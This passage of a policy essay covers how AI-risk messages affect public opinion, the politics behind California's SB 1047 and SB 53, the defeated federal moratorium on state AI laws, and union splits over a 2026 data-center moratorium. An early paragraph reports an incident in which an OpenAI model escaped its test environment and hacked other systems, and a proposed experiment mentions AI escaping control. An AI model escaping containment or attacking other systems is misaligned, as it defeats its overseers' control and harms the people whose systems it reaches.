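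If people mainly doubt that a catastrophe will happen, a real incident should persuade them more than an expert's warning. The research firm Engagious had an unplanned chance to check this in July and August 2026, when it played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Its report *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with jobs, data centers, children and privacy, then moved to future catastrophes and a list of rules.

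In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious thinks the story made catastrophe seem plausible to them.

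The firm published no scores and named no client. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed rules, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That result is more useful for coalitions, because it suggests that a partner worried about extinction could win their support for those rules without first changing their minds about the danger.

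### Concern, support and votes

Message tests are easy to misread because worrying about a harm, wanting a rule and voting on the issue are different things. A coalition partner that increases one may not increase the others.

Americans express a great deal of concern about AI when pollsters ask, but they rank it below most other issues. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which does not identify who paid for its surveys, 79 per cent of respondents in March 2026 were concerned about the government "not having a plan to protect workers from job losses" caused by AI. Sixty-nine per cent thought AI would be harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. Yet AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. AI ranked 30th of 40 in the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced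 for the climate coalition America Is All In.

Small changes in wording can produce differences as large as those campaigners hope to find. In the same March survey, 52 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year, but 56 per cent were concerned about this happening "because of" AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since anyone who fears losing a job to AI should also fear losing a job. Naming a cause seems to have made the loss easier to imagine.

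People still mention jobs when they volunteer their own worries about AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults, whose most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation, not extinction.

In a 2025 poll listed by the campaign group Public Citizen, 80 per cent of American adults, including 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. With support already this high, a better reason for rules can add only a little. A coalition could do more by making the issue matter to people who already agree.

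The message that raises the most concern does not always build the most support. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a study of 1,200 Americans in which a fearful message about existential risk raised perceptions of the danger most, but a more hopeful appeal produced greater support for regulation.

The gap between support and action was wider still in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people an invented politician's statement on AI and automation. In the control group, who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised this by 6.7 percentage points. A statement that combined the gloomy predictions with hopeful ones raised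 it by 4.0 points. The study had funding from the Italian province of Bolzano.

But people who read the balanced or optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing than the control group to sign a petition. The balanced statement thus increased demand for policy but reduced willingness to act on it. Of the conditions in these experiments, reading that statement is the closest to hearing conflicting accounts of AI, so the result gives mixed-motive coalitions some reason for caution. Still, one politician admitting uncertainty is very different from two allies contradicting each other. Intentions were also a poor guide to action, since almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3 per cent did.

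Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes. They told each person about one Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions, chosen at random: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants serving data centers. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly among their own voters. Toscano and Stone warn that people's statements about switching votes deserve "a grain of salt". Their respondents also didn't have to weigh AI against prices, immigration or abortion, as real voters do.

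Blue Rose also tested advertisements, but it measured support for Democrats, not for any AI rule. One sample script began "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis. The objection is fair, and it matters to allies as well as voters. A union that used the claim would be predicting a collapse in jobs that many of its allies among the critics of AI hype consider impossible.

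Polling on data centers offers a rough check on whether one concern displaces another outside the laboratory. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a data center in people's own area rose by 12 points between March and the summer of 2026, while views on regulating AI stayed almost the same. The growing opposition did not seem to reduce support for regulation or increase it. Allies who expect a local fight to win support for wider rules would probably have to make the connection themselves.

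People who share a reason for concern do not necessarily want the same policy. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that higher utility bills are the greatest worry about data centers across party lines. Yet a plan that protected consumers from higher costs and environmental damage appealed to more people than one that only slowed or stopped construction.

### Changing the reason or changing the policy

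Climate campaigners faced a similar problem earlier, because many people accepted that climate change was real but did not make it their top priority. One idea was to offer a more attractive reason for the same policy. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this in two survey experiments with 1,675 people, reported in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). They justified cuts in greenhouse gases by citing climate risk, new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. The alternative reasons did not reliably raise support, and Bernauer and McGrath advised campaigners to keep climate risk as the main argument.

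Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes varied the policy itself in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020). They asked Americans to choose between randomly assembled packages of measures. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made a climate package more popular.

The two results are compatible. Someone who cares about wages gains little from hearing that a carbon limit might create jobs, but does gain from a higher minimum wage. This suggests that a union's demands may help an AI coalition more than its account of the harm. A bill that combined safety tests with notice of AI-related layoffs would give workers something definite. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76 per cent of respondents wanted employers to report such layoffs.

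Of the climate findings, this one bears most directly on coalitions, since partners normally bring demands as well as reasons. But the participants judged hypothetical packages. A real package would also draw opposition to each of its parts. For example, employers who had no objection to safety tests might fight the rule on layoffs. Bernauer and McGrath's result concerns individual messages, so it doesn't show whether a new reason works better when a trusted group gives it, or whether it brings that group's money and members into the campaign.

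### Weak arguments and other people's values

A coalition that writes one joint text has to decide how many reasons to include. Adding more does not always help, as Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar showed with drug advertisements in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (2017). American rules made advertisers list common minor side effects as well as serious ones. In six experiments, compared with people who saw only the serious side effects, those who saw the full list judged the drug's side effects less severe overall and were more attracted to the drug.

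People seem to have averaged the side effects when they should have added them up. If someone rates the severity of a stroke at 9 out of 10 and a dry mouth at 2, the average is only 5.5, even though the two together are worse than a stroke alone. A statement that warns of human extinction and then complains about irritating chatbots could seem less serious for the same reason.

Nobody has shown that one warning about AI weakens another. The drug findings may not carry over, because side effects all bear on whether a drug is safe, while readers may see job loss and extinction as separate issues. Which argument is weak also depends on the audience. Extinction is the gravest harm on the list, but a reader who thinks it absurd will find it a weak argument, and including it could dilute a strong case about children. The dilution finding concerns arguments combined in one message, so it applies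 much more to a coalition's joint declaration than to partners who each publish their own reasons.

Separate statements also let each partner speak to its own supporters. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, 2015) examined this approach, known as moral reframing. When people were asked to persuade the other political side, fewer than one in ten used arguments that reflected the other side's values, though such arguments worked better. Conservatives became more favourable to universal health care after reading about the spread of disease, which appeals to a concern for purity, than after reading about fairness. Liberals were more open to military spending when the argument for it was based on equality.

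These experiments tested individual messages on individual readers, but they suggest a practical advantage of coalitions. A pastor can talk about human dignity and a union official about fair treatment, without imitating each other. Dagan and Teles drew a similar lesson from prison reform, where conservatives needed to hear the case from other conservatives. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific AI rules more readily than the general idea of "more regulation", so coalitions may also need to be careful about what they call a shared demand.

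The experiments don't test how a message affects people it wasn't meant for. In a public campaign, a secular union member may hear what a pastor told a congregation. Feinberg and Willer's participants each read only one argument, so the results can't show whether hearing an ally appeal to unfamiliar values puts people off.

### An experiment with allies who disagree

None of these studies tests what happened in the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter, when people who agreed on some policies told the public that their potential partners were wrong about the danger. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to seven groups and keeping one demand the same for all of them, such as independent safety tests before a company releases a new AI model.

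| Group | Who speaks | What they say | Industry reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The demand only | No |
| 2 | Union leader | Employers use AI to cut jobs | No |
| 3 | Safety researcher | Future AI could escape control | No |
| 4 | Both | Both reasons, with no dispute | No |
| 5 | Both | Both reasons, but the union leader calls the fear of escape hype | No |
| 6 | Both, then a lobbyist | As in group 4 | The lobbyist calls the fear of escape hype |
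| 7 | Both, then a lobbyist | As in group 5 | The lobbyist quotes the union leader calling it hype |

Comparing group 4 with groups 2 and 3 would show what a partner adds. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show how much damage contradiction does. The lobbyist makes the same claim in groups 6 and 7, but in group 7 he can attribute it to one of the researcher's allies. If quoting the ally does no extra damage, the allies have less to fear from arguing in public.

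Participants should rate the likelihood and impact of each harm separately, then say whether they support the tests. They should also choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other issues, and get a chance to act, for example by sending a real message to their representative. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

If about 60 per cent of people support the tests, detecting a 4-percentage-point difference between two groups would take roughly 2,350 people in each, with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. Seven groups would need about 16,500 people. Testing whether the lobbyist makes a contradiction more damaging would take about twice as many people in groups 4 to 7, bringing the total for all seven groups to nearly 26,000. Researchers could run a smaller version with legislative staff, who are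 more likely than voters to hear both allies and the lobbyist on the same day.

The experiment would be worth repeating with a pause in AI development as the demand. The case for a pause depends on the researcher's premise much more than the case for independent tests does, so a union leader who called that premise hype would probably weaken the case for a pause more.

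## Why did the alliance defending state AI laws hold?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Unions, child-safety groups, musicians, AI safety groups and Republican governors had all opposed the ban. A year earlier, some of the same groups had backed a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor vetoed. Both alliances were unusually mixed and faced opposition from much of the technology industry, so something else probably explains why only the 2025 alliance succeeded.

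### An actors' union and a bill about disasters

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered AI models costing over $100 million to train, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and put safeguards in place. The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and its final Senate vote 30 to 9, according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed it.

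SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate over SB 1047 until the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, then wrote to him on 9 September urging him to sign it. Variety reports that the union had never before taken a position on AI risks outside entertainment. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, said that actors had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI", and asked why the state shouldn't have basic safety rules for systems that could cause mass harm. The letter cited fake pornographic images of union members, which SB 1047 was not designed to address. The union was using its members' experience as evidence that AI companies needed rules, and the bill would impose some.

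Other supporters reasoned similarly. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reports that the National Organization for Women expected AI disasters to fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women, and that its president saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, compared AI to social media, which had harmed children before anyone regulated it. The service workers' union SEIU, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic gave cautious support after Wiener amended the bill to address its complaints.

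The actors had already got much of what they wanted. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two bills on digital copies of performers, one for the living and one for the dead, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The union's leaders still signed an open letter from artists in support of SB 1047, which the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 24 September. According to The Verge, Sean Astin, an actor on the union's board, told Newsom that SB 1047 was still needed because no other bill sought to regulate the largest models. This is only weak evidence that such groups resist separate concessions, since nobody seems to have offered the two bills in return for the union's silence on SB 1047.

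Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings (Newsom, 2024). He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. So several partners got laws on their narrower concerns, while the bill on catastrophic risks failed. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms when there was still time to change the bill.

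Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the advice of a group of experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models for critical harms and put safeguards in place | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents |
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue and models above a computing threshold |
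| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Civil liability for disasters if safeguards were missing | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Its registered supporters included the state's AFL-CIO federation, an ironworkers' council, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Existential Risk Observatory and Anthropic. Lima-Strong thought it had attracted a broader collection of groups than SB 1047 (*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025). Unions also gained three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster. The safety groups gave up the most, because a company can satisfy the law by explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, without meeting any particular standard. But they did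 get a law, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

Before Newsom signed SB 53, California came close to losing the power to enforce laws like it. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The House passed the bill, including the moratorium, by one vote on 22 May.

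State officials were among the first to object. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) announced a letter to Congress on 16 May from about 40 attorneys general of both parties. In a passage quoted by The Sun (Malaysia), they warned that the ban would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws" from Republican and Democratic legislatures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, told Pluribus News that a decade was "a lifetime in technology". On 26 June, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter opposing the ban on behalf of states, cities and counties. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it the next day. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) notes that many Republican-run states had their own AI laws to protect.

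Opponents outside government had more varied reasons. The Teamsters called the proposal a "power grab by Big Tech" and a direct threat to workers, according to Mills Rodrigo. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and on AI-made sexual images of children. Musicians wanted to keep a 2024 Tennessee law against imitating a singer's voice without permission. AI safety groups hoped that states would regulate the most advanced models while Congress did nothing. On his show, Bannon attacked the ban as a gift to technology companies.

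These opponents never had to agree on a common text. The Republican governors (2025) called the rest of the budget bill "a win for the American people" in their letter and objected only to "one small portion" of it. The AFL-CIO could not have signed that letter because it opposed the whole bill. Each group wrote to the politicians it knew, in language they were used to, and asked them to remove the same clause. Their cooperation was closer to what Nancy Whittier observed among feminists and conservatives, who could support the same bill without becoming allies, than to the negotiated declaration that came out of New Orleans.

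### The offer to children and artists

A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision in it must affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, so a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

On 29 June, Cruz agreed on new wording with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. The new version shortened the ban from ten years to five, CIO Dive reported. It also exempted state laws on children's safety, deceptive business practices and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

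The table compares the offer with what the main opponents wanted.

| Opponents | What they wanted to protect | What the compromise gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | State laws on chatbots, social media and abusive images | An exemption, subject to the burden test |
| Musicians and actors | Control over their voices and likenesses | An exemption, subject to the burden test |
| Unions | State rules on AI at work and in vehicles | A shorter ban |
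| AI safety groups | State rules for the most advanced models | A shorter ban |
| Governors and attorneys general | The power of states to make and enforce their own laws | A shorter ban and a few exemptions |

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the wording was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection, and that Congress should pass measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state laws. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

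The burden test is probably the main reason why the offer failed. Almost any useful rule on chatbots costs the company something, so a company could have argued in court that the rule was an undue burden. Suppose that a child-safety group values keeping all state AI laws at 100 and keeping only those on children at 80. If the exemption were secure, the group should take it unless it thinks the alliance has more than an 80 per cent chance of defeating the ban. If it expects courts to strike down half of those laws, the exemption is worth 40, and the group should refuse as long as the chance of defeating the ban is above 40 per cent. (This assumes that a group that refuses and then loses gets no exemption at all.)

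There was also no one who could clearly accept the offer on the alliance's behalf. In the NAFTA fight, seven environmental organisations told the administration what would win their support, and most of them endorsed the result. Cruz negotiated with a senator, who could promise her own vote but not the approval of parents or musicians. When parents and musicians objected, she had little reason to defend a text meant to protect them.

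What the groups expected to need later also mattered. An exemption for voices and likenesses would have covered the harms musicians already knew about, but a songwriter might soon want a state law on something else, such as the use of songs to train AI, and would have had to go five years without one. The attorneys general had made the related point that Congress was proposing no rules to replace the state laws it would suspend.

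Some parents have since refused an even better trade. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report on the Pro-Human Assembly, quotes Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. She was campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, but said that she and the parents of social media victims would not accept a good version of it in exchange for a bad AI law: "we don't trade lives". That trade would have given them a new federal law, whereas the 2025 exemption would only have left existing state laws in place. Garcia's position is hard to fit into the decision model, which assumes that any partner will leave if the offer is large enough. But she spoke before any vote on such a trade, and other parents might choose differently if a strong child-safety law were within reach.

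### Why it is easier to stop a law than to write one

Everyone who opposed the moratorium could keep the state law they cared about. Tennessee's musicians and safety researchers could oppose it together without the musicians taking a position on how California should regulate catastrophic risk, or the researchers taking one on voice imitation. The supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53, by contrast, had to agree on which companies to cover, what to require of them and how to punish violations, and each decision could have driven away a partner.

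The more disputed clauses a bill has, the less likely a coalition is to agree on it. Suppose three groups are negotiating a bill with five disputed clauses, and each group has an 80 per cent chance of accepting any one clause. If the chances are independent, a single group will accept the whole bill about 33 per cent of the time, and all three will do so less than 4 per cent of the time. If they only have to decide whether to oppose a ban, and each has the same 80 per cent chance of saying yes, all three will agree about 51 per cent of the time. Real groups bargain over clauses and trade one for another, so the gap should be smaller in practice, but it won't disappear.

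Lawmaking procedure also favors the side trying to block a bill. SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it. The moratorium passed the House, but its opponents needed to stop it only once, and they did so in the Senate. If they had needed to win in the House, the Senate and the White House, as they would to pass a federal AI law, they would have failed in the House.

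### What else could explain 99 votes?

The size of the majority is weak evidence of how many senators disliked the ban. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the amendment was likely to pass, so senators who supported the ban had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus would probably have voted for the amendment, so it needed only four Republicans to pass. The alliance's achievement was to win over those four, or to make them confident enough to defy the White House, and Blackburn may well have been one of them.

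Many Republicans also believe that states should govern themselves, which gave them a reason to oppose the ban that was unrelated to children, jobs or extinction. The 17 governors who signed the June letter led states with 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including the majority leader, John Thune. A senator who ignored both the governor and the attorney general of their own state would have had to explain why. This is a strong rival explanation, and I doubt the ban would have failed so quickly without the governors.

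But belief in states' rights does not explain Blackburn's part in the alliance, since she wanted a federal law to come first and later proposed a national rulebook of her own. Federalism was partly one more motive among several. A governor, a pastor and a safety researcher could all support letting the states decide while disagreeing about what the decisions should be.

The budget process both helped and hurt the ban. It lowered the votes needed from 60 to a simple majority. But it also forced Cruz to tie the ban to broadband money, which rural states wanted, and gave senators no separate debate on AI. Trump wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July, so Republican leaders had little reason to risk tax cuts for one contested clause. If the budget process was the main reason for the defeat, the ban should have done better in a different bill, and Republican leaders soon tried one.

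### One national rule

On 17 November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said he and other Republicans were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, arguing that "overregulation by the States" threatened the growth AI investment was bringing. Marc Andreessen called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer". *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, backlash erupts* (2025) describes the week's events.

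Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument that separate state rules are harder on small companies. If a company has to spend $20,000 checking its product against each state's rules, the checks for all 50 states cost $1 million. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up might have to stay out of some states. Companies also often prefer to build one product that meets the strictest rules, so a large state can end up making policy for people who never voted for its legislators. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has compared AI with railroads and aviation, where he thinks the United States did best with clear national rules. Supporters also argue that delay would help China.

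Even some supporters of state laws accept part of this argument. In its letter backing SB 53, Anthropic wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The argument is strongest when Congress has a national rule ready. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked the states' rules without providing a national one. The worry about start-ups is also a weak objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, but a stronger one to laws that cover small firms.

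The opposition returned quickly. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that preemption would take away states' sovereignty, and Bannon complained that its supporters wanted to pass it "in the dark of night". Justin reported for Bloomberg Government that the Republican governors of Arkansas and Utah also opposed it. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced another joint letter, and the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published one from House members. In early December, Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill.

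This second defeat makes the budget process a weaker explanation, because the defence bill had no link to broadband money. It doesn't show how much the alliance mattered compared with the governors or the Senate vote count. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had promised to block it if it included preemption.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws, but he can direct federal agencies to fight them. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, reports that Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told two advisers to recommend a federal law that would override those in conflict with his policy. The order exempted state child-safety laws from this recommendation. With this exemption, the White House repeated part of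 the offer that had failed in June, this time without a burden test.

It did not satisfy the critics on the right. Mitchell describes three groups in Trump's coalition that opposed the technology industry: populists worried about jobs, social conservatives worried about families, and people worried about China. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, thought all three could support a bill that Blackburn said Trump had asked her to introduce. It would create one federal rulebook, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The bill threatens the alliance more seriously than the 2025 exemptions did, because social conservatives and musicians might accept preemption in return for good federal protections, leaving unions and safety groups to defend the remaining state laws.

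Labor groups kept opposing preemption in 2026 for their own reasons. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* describes a letter that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and over 40 labor and civil-rights organisations sent to Congress that spring. They wanted states to remain free to deal with AI systems that threaten workers' rights, discriminate, invade privacy or destabilise families' finances. The summary of the letter mentions neither extinction nor states' rights. In September, Perriello's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026) drew on his own campaign for Congress to describe how voters felt. His comparison fits the fear of losing jobs to a deal made in Washington. But part of the opposition to NAFTA had accepted a side agreement in 1993, whereas no major partner in the AI alliance had yet accepted one.

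Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the National Law Review now considers preemption "far less likely". Most Democratic proposals would set a federal minimum and let states go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Trump can veto bills and challenge state laws in court until January 2029, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

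With less to block, the partners will have to decide what they want Congress to pass, and Democrats already disagree about licensing and liability. According to the National Law Review, children's online safety is likely to be one of the few subjects on which both parties can agree. If Congress passes a children's safety law on its own, parents will get their main demand without trading anything for it, and the unions and safety groups will have to persuade them to keep supporting the alliance's other demands.

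## Why did a halt to data centers divide unions and safety campaigners?

Many electricians and laborers earn their living by building data centers, so a halt to construction would threaten their jobs. The alliance that defended state AI laws in 2025 didn't have this problem, because none of its members had to give up anything if it won. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt in March 2026, a few unions supported it and several of the largest campaigned against it. Safety campaigners also had doubts, partly because they thought some of the most popular arguments against data centers were wrong.

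### One halt with many conditions

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center as any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the liquid cooling or high-powered server racks typical of AI computing. Companies would have to stop building and upgrading these sites, but they could keep training and running models in existing ones.

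The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met every condition in the table and expressly ended the moratorium.

| What the new laws would have to ensure | Who would benefit most |
|---|---|
| Federal officials approve AI products before release, checking for threats to families' well-being, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" | People worried about extinction, parents, civil libertarians |
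| Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in AI companies' wealth | Workers whose jobs AI could take |
| New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities can reject them | Neighbors |
| New data centers create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Construction workers |

To stop companies from building abroad instead, the sponsors would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, describes the export ban as a way to end a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or "build an AI that destroys the planet".

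Neighbors would get what they wanted as soon as the bill passed. The rest of the coalition would get bargaining power, because companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to accept rules on safety and jobs. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could end the halt without meeting the conditions. Companies would probably offer the smallest concessions that could win a majority, such as guarantees on electricity bills and union wages. Neighbors and construction workers might then stop defending the halt, and the safety conditions would be lost.

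The bill also addresses fears of extinction less well than its sponsors suggest. Officials would review products before release, but a model could escape control while a company was still training or testing it. Because the halt applies to buildings, companies could still use their existing computers to train more capable models. The halt would probably slow them down over several years as they ran short of computing power, but the San Francisco marchers wanted a pause.

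Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. In March, the sponsors' summary had said that unsafe AI products threaten "the future of humanity", among other things. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) ends the same sentence with "long-term economic and social stability" instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still contains the original phrase, so only the public summary changed. Her office gave no reason, but the change would make the bill easier to present to people on the labor left who dislike talk of extinction.

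Neither version was close to passing. A forecaster quoted in Understanding AI put the chance at "less than zero", and Sanders was still the Senate bill's only sponsor at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026).

### Which unions took which side

Labor was less united than it looked at the April event where union leaders stood beside Sanders. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that about half a dozen leaders from AFL-CIO unions attended, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown.

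| Union or federation | Position on the moratorium | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses it | Hospitals are using untested AI to cut staffing, override nurses' judgment and watch workers |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown, but had not formally endorsed the bill by June | Rules should come before employers use AI to monitor or replace people |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support it, although its affiliate, the American Association of University Professors, does | Wants safeguards, and defers to the AFL-CIO on data centers |
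| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Opposes it | A ban would cost its members jobs and communities tax revenue |
| North America's Building Trades Unions | Champions data centers | They provide much of the available construction work |
| AFL-CIO | Opposes it | Companies can build data centers responsibly and with union labor |

Truthout (2026) lists the flight attendants among the bill's backers in August. They may have endorsed it over the summer, or Truthout may have counted their president's support for a slowdown as an endorsement.

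In *Resolution 7* (2026), from the AFL-CIO's June convention in Minneapolis, delegates accused "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing AI into every corner of society and spending a fortune to prevent regulation. They told politicians to choose between the companies and working people. They also demanded that companies build and run data centers in the United States with union labor, pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and disclose more about their operations.

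The resolution does not mention a moratorium, but when Mueller, a reporter for Semafor, suggested to AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler that she would not support one, she agreed, answering "No". Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation in Massachusetts, argued that hospitals and universities need data centers too, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and compare how AI was affecting their industries.

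### Whose jobs count?

The building trades and the nurses both say they are protecting jobs. Construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects, and if nothing is being built they have to live on unemployment benefits. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, was angry that legislators dismissed data-center jobs as temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he said in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026).

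Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, took the opposite view in remarks to Politico quoted by Truthout. He saw little benefit in brief, well-paid union work if many long-term jobs were lost as a result. His argument is strong if a halt would prevent those losses. But if companies build in another state or abroad instead, local electricians lose the work and AI still threatens the office workers.

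The amount of construction work at stake is unclear. Bloomberg Law, citing the Census Bureau, puts data centers at 2.3 per cent of US construction spending. Plautz, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives nearly 30 per cent, probably for a narrower category. Even if the lower figure is right, the work matters a great deal to union branches in places such as Northern Virginia, where data centers are concentrated.

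The sponsors' offer to construction workers was that any data center built after the halt would have to create union jobs. The building trades might still refuse it. Suppose a union now gets data-center work worth 100 a year, and the new labor standards would raise this to 120. Over ten years, the union would earn 1,000 without a halt, and it would earn more with one only if building resumed within about 20 months. Congress would need to pass laws on AI safety, job losses, wealth and electricity before then, and few unions would expect that.

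Construction unions can also get similar labor standards without a halt. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, worked with union leaders to write proposed data-center standards that would require prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs per project. A dozen other states already attach wage or labor rules to their tax incentives. In March 2026, OpenAI and the building trades also announced a joint effort on labor standards and apprenticeships, and Microsoft expanded its partnership with them in April. Separate concessions like these can draw a partner away from a coalition, although most of these unions had never joined this one.

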